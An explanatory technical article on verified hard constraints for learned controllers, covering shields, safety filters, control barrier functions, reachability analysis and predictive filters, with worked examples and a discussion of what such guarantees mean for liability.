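# Verified hard constraints on learned controllers: what they guarantee for safety and liability

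## What is a hard constraint on a learned controller?

A hard constraint on a learned controller is a limit that separate code enforces on every action of a machine, whatever the controller proposes. A learned controller is a program that was trained to choose actions, either on recorded data or by trial and error. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with numbers (the parameters) that training adjusts. These networks steer robot arms, drones and cars. They are hard to verify because nobody wrote down the rules they follow. The code that enforces the limit can be short and conventional, so engineers can prove what it does without analyzing the inside of the network.

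### The control loop

An automatic machine repeats the same loop many times a second. Sensors, such as cameras or a distance meter, measure the machine and its surroundings. Software uses the measurements to estimate the state, which is the set of quantities that matter for what happens next, such as position, speed, and the locations of nearby objects. The controller takes the state and outputs an action, such as a motor speed or a braking force. Actuators (motors, brakes, valves) carry out the action, the world changes a little, and the sensors measure again.

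In a conventional controller, an engineer writes the rule that maps states to actions, often from the physics of the machine. A learned controller gets that rule from training, mainly through imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, people record demonstrations, each a sequence of states and the actions the demonstrator took, and training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs resemble the recorded actions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this for vision-language-action controllers, which are networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Such training reproduces the recorded behaviour but enforces nothing at run time, so even a well-trained controller "cannot guarantee safe execution". In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, usually in simulation, instead of learning from demonstrations.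 A scoring rule assigns each outcome a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

Some developers use one network for nearly the whole control loop. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building systems that process raw sensor data and directly output steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo, a competitor, objects that it is hard to understand how such a system reaches a decision.

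The problem also arises in a much simpler machine, a cart driving towards a wall on a straight track. Its state is its distance from the wall and its speed. Its learned controller, trained to deliver loads quickly, chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. The cart has braked in time in every training run so far, but the people who work beside the wall want to know whether it always will.

### Why tests and inspection fall short

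A test covers only the situations that occur in it. For the cart, engineers could test a fine grid of distances and speeds and cover nearly everything. No such grid exists for a street or a kitchen. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of miles of testing to demonstrate the reliability the field commonly demands. Commercial aviation sets the limit for its worst failures at about one per billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 114 years to log that many hours. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver and still writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*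 (2026) that finding every edge case on the road is impossible.

A controller's good test record may also not hold when conditions change. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen current robot controllers through 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks. Both runs in a pair began with identical actions, but in one of them something then changed: the target moved, the camera shifted, or an obstacle appeared. Every controller's success rate fell after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Depending on the controller, 20.8% to 56.1% of the tasks it completed in the unchanged run failed in the changed one. Success in one scene is therefore weak evidence of success in a slightly different scene. These figures do not measure risk, because a failure to finish a task need not be dangerous.

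The other route is inspection. An engineer can learn almost nothing from looking at the parameters of a large network, so researchers use verification tools, which try either to prove that every input in some range leads to an acceptable output or to find a counterexample. In their report on the tools' annual competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem. The controllers among the competition's benchmarks are small. A drone's flight controller has 275 parameters, each network in a family for aircraft collision avoidance has about 13,000, and a system that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images has about 200,000. The largest network in the benchmarks has 138 million parameters, but it only classifies pictures. Vision transformers,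 an architecture common in modern image processing, are so difficult to verify that the proposers of one benchmark cut them down to two or three layers.

Tools that check the network as it runs on a computer, including rounding errors, can handle only smaller networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts their upper limit at 64 to 512 neurons, the network's basic computing units.

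Size is one difficulty. Another is that a typical competition task covers only a single pass through the network, checking whether the outputs satisfy a condition for all inputs in a given range. Whether a robot hits somebody depends on thousands of passes, and each output affects the next input through the robot's physical surroundings.

### Penalties, cost limits and hard constraints

Developers mostly try to make the controller itself safer during training. The simplest method is a penalty, which subtracts points each time the cart touches the wall in simulation, so that training makes the behavior that led there less likely. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this gives no guarantee of safety, even after training has ended and the controller only uses what it has learned. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. The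 reward for fast delivery can outweigh a small penalty for an occasional crash, but with a large penalty, training may settle on a cart that hardly moves.

A second method keeps the task score separate from a cost, which counts unsafe events, and requires the average cost to stay at or below a threshold. If C is the total cost of one run and d is the threshold, the requirement is E[C] ≤ d, where E[C] is the average of C over many runs. With one unit of cost per crash and d = 0.01, a controller that crashes in one run out of a hundred meets the requirement. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) observe in *SB-TRPO* that most research on safe reinforcement learning uses a positive threshold (customarily 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks), and that this suits things like battery use or wear, where a small excess does little harm. For collisions, the requirement ought to be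 P(C > 0) = 0, meaning that the probability of any unsafe event is zero.

In theory, the average can express that too, because costs are never negative and an average of exactly zero rules out any crash. Wagner and colleagues therefore trained controllers towards zero cost on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using their own method and ten established ones. Their method finished 98% to 100% of runs without a violation on the three easier tasks, but only 66% to 79% on the four harder ones. Some of the other methods were safer on the harder tasks, but the best reached only 93%, with a negative task score. Their explanation is that violations are rare, so training gets only a sparse and noisy signal from them. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

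A zero in the training objective is thus a target that training can miss. A hard constraint instead acts while the machine is running, on each action before it reaches the actuators, and leaves the network's parameters unchanged. If the cart's controller outputs full acceleration two metres from the wall, the constraint code replaces the command, however rarely the controller outputs such commands.

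Hard constraints need an accurate description of the machine, and they tend to forbid some actions that would have been harmless. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends them where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions or voltage limits in a power grid. It finds soft methods adequate for preferences, for recoverable slips such as a slightly excessive speed, and for exploration in simulation. It advises using both, with penalties during training and a hard constraint during operation. That seems right, because the constraint will seldom have to interrupt a controller that seldom proposes unsafe actions, and the guarantee does not depend on how well the controller was trained.

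### What a guarantee states

To prove anything about the cart, engineers first need a precise statement of what must not happen. A safety property states that some bad event never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability. One example is "the cart never touches the wall." A deadline, such as a drone arriving within 30 minutes, is also a safety property, because a finite recording can prove that the drone missed it. "The drone arrives eventually" is not a safety property, because no finite recording could prove it false. The probabilistic version is for hazards that nobody can rule out entirely, such as another aircraft flying erratically.

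The proof also needs a model, which is a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings. For the cart, the model describes how braking, speed and distance are related and includes the maximum braking force. A model may include disturbances up to a certain size, such as wind below a given speed, and it can omit anything that doesn't affect safety, such as a parcel's destination.

Engineers can use the model to work out the safe set, which contains the states from which, according to the model, some permitted action always keeps the system safe. This set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed, but braking can no longer prevent the crash, so the car is already outside the safe set. For the cart, a short calculation from speed and braking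 force gives the boundary of the safe set. The constraint code must keep the cart within this boundary, because waiting until the cart touches the wall would always be too late.

Every guarantee takes the same conditional form. If the machine starts inside the safe set, the model is right and the assumptions hold, the named bad event does not occur. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds for any main controller, so a developer can retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the proof.

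The code, hardware and assumptions included in the conditions make up the trusted part, and all of them must be right for the guarantee to hold. On the cart, the trusted part consists of the distance sensor, the brakes, the constraint code, the computer that runs it, and the assumption that the track is dry enough for the brakes to grip. An error in any of these can cause the cart to hit the wall even though the proof is valid.

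A real system has a longer list of conditions. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts constraint code around a learned controller for a robot arm. In simulation, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the arm completed more of its tasks. The proof covers the whole arm and any object it holds, provided that the cameras and the software behind them never underestimate the extent of an obstacle, the motors follow the commanded speeds closely enough, and the held object does not slip. The remaining collision rate of nearly 9% does not contradict the proof, because the proof does not cover runs in which a condition fails. Quoting the proof to a buyer without its conditions would be a mistake.

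Hess and colleagues make the same point about risk in general. A constraint ideally reduces the probability of an uncontrollable situation to zero, but with imperfect sensors and models it can only lower that probability.

### Three designs, and some that only resemble them

Engineers enforce hard constraints in three main ways. A shield is code that blocks or replaces unsafe choices in systems with finitely many states and actions. A safety filter is code that changes a continuous command, such as a speed or a force, only as much as safety requires. A backup controller is a simple controller that takes over when the learned one would take the system out of the safe set. On the cart, the backup controller just applies full braking. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Hess and colleagues count the switch to a backup controller as a kind of safety filter, and Hobbs and colleagues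 group all three methods under run time assurance.

A constraint can be called hard without any proof that it holds. Waymo's cars have a separate layer that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law. The company calls this layer both a hard backstop and "AI-based". *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) goes further and makes the filter itself a learned component. One network estimates whether an action would break a rule that the user has stated in ordinary language, and if so, a second learned controller takes over. Such designs can handle rules that nobody knows how to write as equations, and they may well prevent accidents. But a conditional guarantee would then have to assume that another trained network gives the right answer, and the constraint was meant to make that kind of assumption unnecessary.

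### Where liability comes in

A machine with a hard constraint has two parts, the constraint code and the learned controller. The constraint code has a written specification that states which event it must prevent and under which assumptions. There is no comparable document for the learned controller because, as Hess and colleagues put it, large parts of its functionality lie in the training data. After an accident, investigators can check whether the constraint code met its specification. They can also establish what the learned controller did, but there may be no written rule for that situation to compare it with.

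The learned controller and the constraint code often come from different companies, and the brakes and sensors from still others. If the cart hits the wall, the constraint code may have contained an error, or the brakes may have been weaker than specified in the model. If a load slides off during hard braking and injures someone, every component may have worked as specified, because the safety property did not cover loads. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the command that the main controller outputs from the command that reaches the machine. A log of both shows whether the network output the harmful command, and whether the constraint code passed the network's command on or replaced it.

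## How does a shield block unsafe choices?

A shield is essentially a lookup table that lists, for each state in the model, the actions that cannot lead to harm. During operation, the shield looks up the current state and blocks every action not on the list. Computing the table beforehand is the difficult part, because an action that does no damage now may lead to a state where damage is unavoidable. The computation needs a finite number of states and actions, so engineers divide the surroundings into cells and time into steps.

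### The safety game

Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate the computation on a delivery drone flying over a city grid with numbered columns and lettered rows. Some cells, including 5A and 5B, contain buildings. In the corner of the grid they work through, the drone can steer north or east, but a south-westerly wind may push it north-east instead. For example, steering north from 3A takes it to 3B, or to 4B if the wind interferes.

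For an absolute guarantee, it does not matter how likely the wind is to interfere. The calculation treats the flight as a game between two players, called a safety game. The controller picks an action, the environment picks one of that action's possible outcomes, and the environment wins if the drone ever enters an unsafe state. An algorithm works backwards from the crashes to find the states in which the controller can always avoid losing:

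1. Mark all unsafe states (here, the cells with buildings).
2. Add every state in which each available action has at least one outcome in the marked set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions whose outcomes all lie outside the marked set.

The first round marks cell 4A because either action there can end in the building in 5B. Steering north leads to 4B or, with wind, to 5B, and steering east leads to 5A or 5B. Cell 3A is marked once 4B is, because the wind can carry the drone from 3A to 4B on either action. The second round adds the cells from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, and the third adds those from which it can force one in three.

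The states that remain form the safe set. Each has at least one allowed action, because otherwise step 2 would have added it to the marked set. Allowed actions lead only to states in the safe set, so a drone that starts there stays there indefinitely, whichever allowed actions the controller chooses. The procedure's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Engineers can derive a shield from a machine-checked proof instead of a game.

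### Offering a list or replacing a choice

A shield can apply the table at two points in the control loop. A pre-shield gives the controller the list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield replaces the controller's choice if it is not on the list. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that both follow from the same solution of the game. Both keep the drone out of the marked cells, and they differ mainly in their effect on training.

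A network that chooses among a few actions typically outputs a score for each. A pre-shield masks the blocked actions, so the network can select only from the rest. The training algorithm must accept masks, as several common ones do, and then no training time goes to blocked actions. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) reports that masks helped most early in training, when an unmasked controller was still learning the basic rules of its task. But masks based on overly strict rules of thumb kept the controller from finding the best behavior.

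A post-shield works with any training algorithm, since it only overwrites the controller's output. But suppose a drone's controller proposes east and the shield executes north. If training credits the resulting reward to east, the controller learns to propose an action that never took place. Könighofer and colleagues and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both advise crediting the executed action instead. Developers must also choose the replacement action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists a fixed action such as braking, the lowest-risk action, and the allowed action that the controller rates highest. The last option changes the learned behavior least.

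A pre-shield leaves investigators less evidence after an accident than a post-shield does, because the controller makes no unsafe proposals to log. Recording the scores of the blocked actions would narrow this gap.

In the first experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a second drone shared the grid, and the model assumed it was trying to collide with the first. They trained controllers with and without a pre-shield, five runs each. The shielded controller never collided, even during training, and learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time the unshielded one took. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. The unshielded controller eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions. In a similar experiment by Pranger and Könighofer, the unshielded controller never learned to avoid its opponent, and the number of times it was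 caught rose throughout training. In both experiments the model matched the simulation, so the absence of collisions is not evidence that a shield would prevent them in a real city.

### When some risk is unavoidable

If a sensor can fail at any moment and cause a crash, the algorithm marks every state and leaves nothing to allow. A probabilistic shield permits a limited amount of risk instead. For each state s and action a, it uses

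risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. m(s′) is the probability of harm within a set number of steps from s′, called the horizon, if all later actions are chosen to minimize that probability. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky one. The horizon is usually finite, because an event with even a tiny probability at each step is almost certain to happen eventually.

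In their second experiment, Könighofer and colleagues gave the wind a 5% chance of displacing the drone and used a horizon of 20 steps. They compared shields with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 against using no shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. The two shields that allowed some risk led to faster learning and higher rewards than a threshold of zero or no shield. Without a shield, the drone learned a short, narrow route close to the buildings, and with a threshold of zero it made a long detour around them.

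The weakness of this formula is that m(s′) assumes the controller will act as safely as possible from the next step onwards, but nothing forces it to. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step task. In each step, the controller chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which has a 10% probability of causing harm. The safety property allows a total probability of harm of 10%. The shield permits B in the first step, because a controller that chooses A from then on stays within the limit. The calculation starts afresh at each later step and gives the same answer, so a controller can choose B all four times. The probability of harm is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

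Forbidding B would work here, but in other tasks the same rule would leave the controller no action. The other remedy is to permit B only if the controller has not used it before, which requires a shield with memory. Könighofer and colleagues prefer shields without memory because shields with memory are hard to compute and block actions on account of earlier risks that did not lead to an accident. That may be a sensible trade-off for making training safer. But the threshold of a shield without memory does not limit the probability of an accident over a whole mission, and a manufacturer should not present it as such a limit.

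A shield can also miss risk if its horizon is too short. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested shields with a 5% threshold on a choice between two roads, each 100 steps long. One road was safe, and the other gave a higher reward but could end in an accident. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let the controller take the risky road, and 40.1% of runs ended unsafely, the same share as without a shield. A horizon of 100 steps cut unsafe runs to zero but lowered the average reward from 9.57 to 5.12. In another task, flying past checkpoints near a gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

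### Shields that keep count of risk

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, examine what a shield with memory can guarantee. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models with states, actions and transition probabilities.) An absolute shield prevents all harm that the model covers and never interferes with a controller that was already safe. They prove that for a threshold between 0 and 1, no shield can do both in every model.

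The proof uses a fork where the machine goes left or right with equal probability. On each side, the controller can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm, and the total probability of harm must be at most 50%. A controller that causes harm only on the left meets this limit, as does one that causes harm only on the right. A shield that lets both controllers run unchanged must permit the harmful action on each side, so it also permits a controller that chooses the harmful action on both sides and always causes harm.

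A shield must therefore give up at least part of one of the two virtues. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues keeps a running total of the avoidable risk the controller has taken, weighting each risk by the probability of reaching that point. In the four-step task, the first B uses up the whole budget of 10%. A second B would add 0.9 × 10%, or 9%, so the shield blocks it. But at the fork, this shield's total is calculated as if the controller would have behaved harmlessly on the other side, so it permits harm on both sides. The pessimistic shield uses the worst case for the other side. This guarantees that the risk stays within the threshold, but in the experiments the shield was hardly less strict than an absolute shield.

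A saturated shield settles such questions in advance, for example by permitting the harmful action only on the left. It guarantees that the threshold is met, and accepting any further controller would break that guarantee. Heck and colleagues approximate such shields from records of the controller's choices. Their method permits a recorded choice only if the worst controller the shield would then accept still meets the threshold. It can do this online, between runs of the machine, starting from a shield that permits only the safest actions.

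The table shows some of their results for controllers trained without regard to safety. The "usual" shield is a common type that has no memory. Each cell gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of the controller's choices that the shield allowed.

| Task, number of states and threshold | No shield | Absolute shield | Usual shield | Online shield with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 797 states, 1% | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; 100% | 1.0%; 79.0% |
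| Drone delivery, 1,859 states, 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 53.8% |
| Larger drone delivery, 87,000 states, 5% | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 0%; 16.0% | 5.0%; 24.7% |
| Larger drone delivery, 87,000 states, 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 19.7%; 73.3% |

In the first two rows, the usual shield blocked nothing and exceeded the threshold, by a factor of 48 in the power management task. In the third row, it was as strict as an absolute shield. In the last row, it happened to meet the threshold and interfered less than the shield with memory, but nobody could have relied on that in advance. The shield with memory needed little computing time, making more than 700 decisions per second in the slowest case. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of recorded behavior. In most tasks, a version built from existing logs took about 40,000 construction steps to come close to its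 final share of allowed choices.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Heck and colleagues assume the model contains the exact probabilities. Engineers usually have to estimate them, and an estimate can be too low. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval. The method tries every action in every state of a simulator many times, counts the outcomes, and calculates a range that very probably contains the true value. If action B caused harm in 10 of 100 trials, the standard 95% interval runs from about 5% to 18%. With 100 harmful outcomes in 1,000 trials, it narrows to between about 8% and 12%.

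The robust shield then assumes the worst values within the intervals. It also keeps a violation budget, which is the probability of harm that the property still permits. The budget extends an idea from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which attaches a safety number to each state. A harmful outcome counts as 1, and the shield permits a choice only if the worst-case average budget after the step is no larger than the budget before it. In the four-step task with a known risk of 10%, choosing B requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.1, where b is the budget that remains if nothing happens. So b must be zero, and the shield blocks B from then on. If the engineers know only that the risk lies between 8% and 12%, the shield blocks B even the first time, because 0.12 is more than 0.1.

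The guarantee now holds "with high confidence", which was 95% in the experiments. This figure describes the data collection, whereas the threshold limits how often harm occurs when the machine runs. If engineers repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of the resulting shields would keep the probability of harm within the threshold. For the others, some interval could miss the true value, and the proof would not apply. A confidence of 95% therefore does not mean that 95% of runs are safe. When a whole fleet uses the same shield, the guarantee holds for all of its machines or for none.

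Counting is also limited because an outcome that never occurred in the trials may still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that engineers know which outcomes can occur, or that every possible outcome has at least a stated minimum probability. The trusted part then includes whichever assumption they use.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action. Shields that used plain estimates earned good rewards but often broke the threshold when there were few or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields stayed within the threshold. Their rewards were low at first and approached those of a shield with exact probabilities as the samples increased. With too few samples, it was sometimes impossible to construct a robust shield. The experiments are a weak test of the guarantee, however, because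 each evaluation used only 15 runs and four of the six tasks tolerated a violation in up to half of all runs.

A simulator that can start in any chosen state is not always available, so Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities while the controller trains and update the shield every 1,000 runs. In the gravity task, this reduced unsafe runs from 99.2% without a shield to about 4%. It did not help in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, where 8.3% of runs were unsafe with the shield and 7.3% without it. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the controller found an imperfect route early on, and the estimates for that route soon became precise. The route therefore looked safer than ones the controller had hardly tried, and the shield kept the controller on it. The shield is not a hard constraint during training, because their method also lets the controller take occasional random actions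 that the shield would block. Without these actions, the controller might never collect the data needed to relax an overly strict shield.

Updating a shield during operation can also invalidate its proof. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) calculates a safe set from data with a stated confidence. When the same data are repeatedly used to search for a new safe set and update the shield, the paper treats the result as a practical template that needs separate certification.

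Other methods avoid needing a full model by training a second network to estimate risk. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on that network's accuracy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimates to make risky choices less likely without forbidding them, so it does not impose a hard constraint. If a controller is equally inclined towards two manoeuvres with estimated safety probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it will still choose the dangerous one 10% of the time. On a simulated city map, a controller shielded this way committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded one and 83% fewer than one trained with a cost limit.

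### How large the model can be

The number of states grows quickly with the number of moving objects. A grid of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 positions for one drone, 100 million combinations for two drones and a trillion for three. Properties that involve time increase the number further, because the state must include a record of what has happened so far. One task from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has only 225 grid cells, but it requires a robot that touches a bomb to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another. Tracking this takes 22 memory states, which gives 4,950 combinations of cell and memory state.

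A shield's model can be much smaller if it leaves out whatever doesn't affect safety. In a version of the video game Pac-Man, the coins can form up to 2²⁸ patterns, about 268 million, for each arrangement of the player and the ghost. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drop the coins from the shield's model, which leaves 4,624 states. The controller still has access to the coins. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) instead splits the model into connected parts, so that computers can work on them in parallel.

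Könighofer and colleagues write that the best methods can handle billions of states, though practical applications may need far more. The largest model in the experiments here has only about 87,000 states, and the models used by Brorholt and colleagues have at most 2,000. The tool by Pranger and Könighofer stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models. For a robot arm with seven joints, a grid with 100 positions per joint would have 100 trillion cells, even without speeds or obstacles.

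## How can software keep a moving machine inside a safe region?

A moving machine passes through infinitely many positions and speeds, and its controller picks from a continuous range of commands, so no table can list every case. A safety filter instead runs a calculation on the learned controller's command at each control step. For the cart, the calculation fits on one line. For more complicated machines, engineers mostly use control barrier functions, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability or predictive filters.

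### The cart's braking rule

Suppose the cart moves at speed v and its brakes reduce that speed by at least B every second. Stopping takes v/B seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the cart needs a distance of v²/(2B). At 2 m/s with B = 2 m/s², this is 1.00 m.

It may seem safe to let the cart accelerate whenever the wall is further away than that. But the constraint code runs only once per control interval T, and each command stays in force until the next run. If the cart's greatest acceleration is A, the worst case is:

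1. The cart accelerates at A for the whole interval. It covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT.
2. The code runs again and applies the brakes fully. The cart needs another (v + AT)²/(2B) to stop.

Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the rule. The cart may accelerate only if its distance d from the wall satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

With A = 1 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the cart covers 0.205 m during the interval, reaches 2.1 m/s and then needs 1.10 m to stop, for a total of 1.31 m. If it accelerated 1.00 m from the wall, without the extra 31 cm, it would have about 0.80 m left at the next step and would hit the wall at about 1.1 m/s even with full braking.

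*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves this rule with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Its version requires slightly more than the distance above, because a cart with exactly that distance could be touching the wall when it stops. The proof treats A, B and T as symbols, so it holds for any values, and it covers robots that drive in curves. T must include every delay in the sensors, the computer and the actuators. Without an upper limit on T, no distance would be safe, because the code might never run again. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) proves that a similar distance check works for cars, whatever the main controller proposes.

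If the obstacle can move towards the cart at up to speed V, the required distance grows by Vv/B + (A/B + 1)VT. For a person walking towards the cart at 1 m/s, it rises from 1.31 m to 2.46 m. The guarantee also becomes weaker. The person can still walk into the cart, but the cart will be standing still if they touch. Mitsch and colleagues call this passive safety.

So far the rule only determines whether the cart may accelerate fully. A filter can also use it to find the highest safe acceleration, by replacing A with an unknown acceleration a and solving for a. At 2 m/s and 1.25 m from the wall, the filter reduces a command of 1 m/s² to 0.47 m/s². At the same speed, the cart may hold its speed but not increase it at 1.20 m, and it must brake fully at 1.00 m.

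### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives every state a number that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is a positive constant the engineers choose. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the safe set, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it, so h never drops below zero. If a disturbance pushes the machine outside, the condition requires h to rise back toward zero. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give this as one reason barrier functions tolerate some error in the model.

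Suppose a robot holds a tool 10 mm from a boundary, and its controller sets the tool's speed directly. The distance to the boundary can serve as h. With α = 2 per second, the tool may approach the boundary at no more than 2 × 10 = 20 mm/s. At 5 mm the limit is 10 mm/s, and at 1 mm it is 2 mm/s. A tool that always moves at the limit halves its distance to the boundary about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches it.

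Usually many commands satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's command:

minimize ‖u − u_learned‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The command u must also stay within the actuators' limits. If the learned controller commands 50 mm/s towards the boundary and 30 mm/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the boundary to 20 mm/s and keeps the 30 mm/s along it. Commands that move the tool away from the boundary pass unchanged. For many machines, computing the filter's output means solving a quadratic program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

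The control interval, T, also matters. With α = 20 per second, the speed limit 10 mm from the boundary would be 200 mm/s. A filter that runs ten times a second would then let the tool move 20 mm before the next check, taking it through the boundary. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) therefore requires α to be less than 1/T. This limit neglects small errors that build up between steps, so practical filters usually add a margin.

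For the cart, distance alone does not work as a barrier, because the controller commands an acceleration, which changes the speed first and the distance only later. A suitable function subtracts the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2B)

Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Full braking therefore satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set. For every barrier function, engineers have to show that at least one available command does this, which is the hard part. Wabersich and colleagues note that engineers can often show it by hand for simple systems, but that finding barriers for complex machines with limited actuators remains an open research question.

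α affects how cautious the filter is. With α = 2 per second, this barrier lets the cart hold 2 m/s only when the wall is at least 2 m away, compared with 1.20 m under the braking rule. The cart therefore slows earlier and more gently than it needs to.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set, so engineers do not have to guess a suitable h. It is the continuous counterpart of the safety game for the delivery drone. The opponent is now a disturbance, such as wind or another vehicle. Each state x receives a value V(x), which is the smallest safety margin that will ever occur if the controller chooses the best commands and the disturbance is always the worst one the model allows. The calculation works backwards in time:

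1. Define a margin g(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative if the machine has already hit something.
2. Lay a grid over all states and set V equal to g at every point.
3. At each point, work out where every command would lead after one time step under the worst disturbance, and find the command that leads to the highest V.
4. Replace V(x) with that value or with g(x), whichever is smaller.
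5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values stop changing.

In symbols, with f(x, u, d) for the state that follows from command u and disturbance d, steps 3 and 4 are

V_new(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }

The states where V is zero or positive form the largest safe set that the model allows, apart from numerical errors. The cart is simple enough that computing V doesn't require a grid. Its best command is full braking, so V is d − v²/(2B), the same function as the barrier above. At 2 m/s, V is 0.31 m when the cart is 1.31 m from the wall. When the cart is 0.80 m from the wall at the same speed, V is −0.20 m and no command can prevent the crash.

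During operation, the filter only looks up values. If the learned command leads to a state where V is at least zero even under the worst disturbance, the filter passes it on. Otherwise it applies the command with the highest worst-case V. This interferes with the learned controller as rarely as possible, but the commands can jump back and forth near the boundary. Engineers can avoid this by blending the two commands or, where V is smooth, by using V as a barrier function.

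As with shields, the drawback is that the number of states grows quickly. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six state variables. Engineers usually run the calculation in advance, which takes minutes or hours, and the result becomes outdated if the wind or road surface changes.

Graphics processors have made small problems much faster to solve, though the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a pursuit problem with three variables 112 times a second on a single workstation processor, and one with four variables 61 times a second on a coarse grid with 31 points per variable. With 51 points per variable, each solution of the four-variable problem took 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times too long for a controller that runs 30 times a second. At the faster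 speeds, a filter could recalculate the safe set for current conditions while the machine moves. Weekly and Bayen leave testing such a filter to future work.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter never calculates the whole safe set. At each control step, it searches for a single plan that starts from the current state and ends somewhere safe:

1. Take the current state and the learned controller's command.
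2. Search for a sequence of N commands that keeps the predicted states within all limits. It must end in a terminal set, a small set of states where the machine can certainly remain safe, such as standing still. Among all such sequences, choose the one with the first command closest to the learned command.
3. Carry out only the first command.
4. Start again at the next step with new measurements.

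The guarantee follows by induction. If there is a valid plan now, then after its first command the rest of the plan still leads to the terminal set, and adding one more command that keeps the machine there completes the plan again. So a valid plan also exists at the next step, and at every step after that. The argument holds only if the machine ends up where the model predicts. To allow for disturbances, engineers tighten the limits so that the plan stays valid for every deviation included in the model.

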